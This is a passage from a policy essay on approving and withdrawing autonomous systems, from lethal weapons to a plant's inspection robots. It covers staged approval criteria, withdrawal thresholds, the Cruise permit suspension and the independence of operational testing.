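Learning in use depends on whether engineers can find and correct a fault before it does much harm. This is more likely for a gun that often misses drones than for one that shoots down a friendly aircraft once a year. An enemy may also find the fault first and wait to exploit it in an important battle. Proof can cover only what engineers can specify, which includes a gun's firing sector but not, at least with present methods, the difference between a combatant and a civilian.

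Opponents of lethal autonomy make both technical and moral arguments. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 publications and concluded that nobody has a practical way to make software judge whether an attack is proportionate. They also say that developers cannot fully assure reliability, because subsystems interact unpredictably and operations bring unexpected situations. Better technology might answer these objections, but it would not answer the moral objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

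The official can ask each side whether it would change its mind if the machine made half as many mistakes as trained soldiers. Anthropic might change part of its position, since it objects that the technology is not reliable enough *yet*. Guterres's word "repugnant" suggests that he would not change his. If the answer is no, the official should stop asking the developer for more tests, because a legislature or a treaty conference is a better place to decide whether the role should exist.

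My own example of the gun also leaves out other uses of AI that might reduce harm.

According to the Bloomberg report, some targeting experts hope software could compare a planned target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. People holding any of the three positions could accept that role, because the software can only prompt another look.

### Approval in stages

An undecided official can approve a limited role, expand it as evidence accumulates, and withdraw it if the evidence becomes unfavorable. Similarly, under Hegseth's memorandum, approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals where tests support a low or manageable risk. They are also to reuse earlier results, but a weapon needs a new safety review if a material change creates a new risk, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*,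 the department's announcement as reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

The plant could approve its inspection robot like this:

| Stage | Role | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two robots in the widest aisles, by day, at 0.9 m/s | 3,750 meetings with workers and no camera miss |
| 2 | Twenty robots in all suitable aisles, by day, at 1.5 m/s | Scanner, operator and braking figures still within the assurance case |
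| 3 | A hundred robots, by day | Separate camera and operator trials in night lighting |
| 4 | A hundred robots, day and night | Approval expires after a year unless the plant renews it |

The 3,750 meetings would show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than one worker in 1,250, the limit in the assurance case. Two robots working 12 hours a day would need about five months to complete them. The meetings would provide almost no direct evidence of the rate of harmful contacts, so the expansion still depends on the argument that connects camera misses to contacts.

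The plant should write the rules for withdrawal before the first robot starts, when nobody has a reason to make excuses for it. A robot that met its limit would have only a 0.4% chance of a harmful contact during stage 1, so a single contact should end that stage. With 100 robots running day and night, a contact about every 14 months is within the limit. At that rate, the chance of two contacts in two months is only about 1%, so two in that time should stop the fleet. After a single contact, the plant should still investigate, and pause the robots wherever the same thing could happen again.

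Regulators have withdrawn approval in practice. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The state could act quickly because the service required state permits.

The person who can withdraw a system should not depend on its success. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes plans for a new US command for autonomous warfare and lists a single task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. This arrangement may help the task force fix problems sooner after a test, but the same people would be under pressure to deploy the system and to report that it works. The Pentagon's separate office for operational testing should keep the power to object.

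Staging suits lethal roles less well. A first stage could restrict a weapon to uncrewed targets in an area without civilians, but good results there would not show that it can distinguish civilians from combatants in a town. Ending the trial cannot reverse a mistaken killing, and the people at risk have usually not agreed to take part.

Withdrawing the robots also has to remain practical. If the plant dismisses its human inspectors once the robots work well, stopping the fleet will leave nobody to check the pumps, and the manager will be tempted to keep the robots running.
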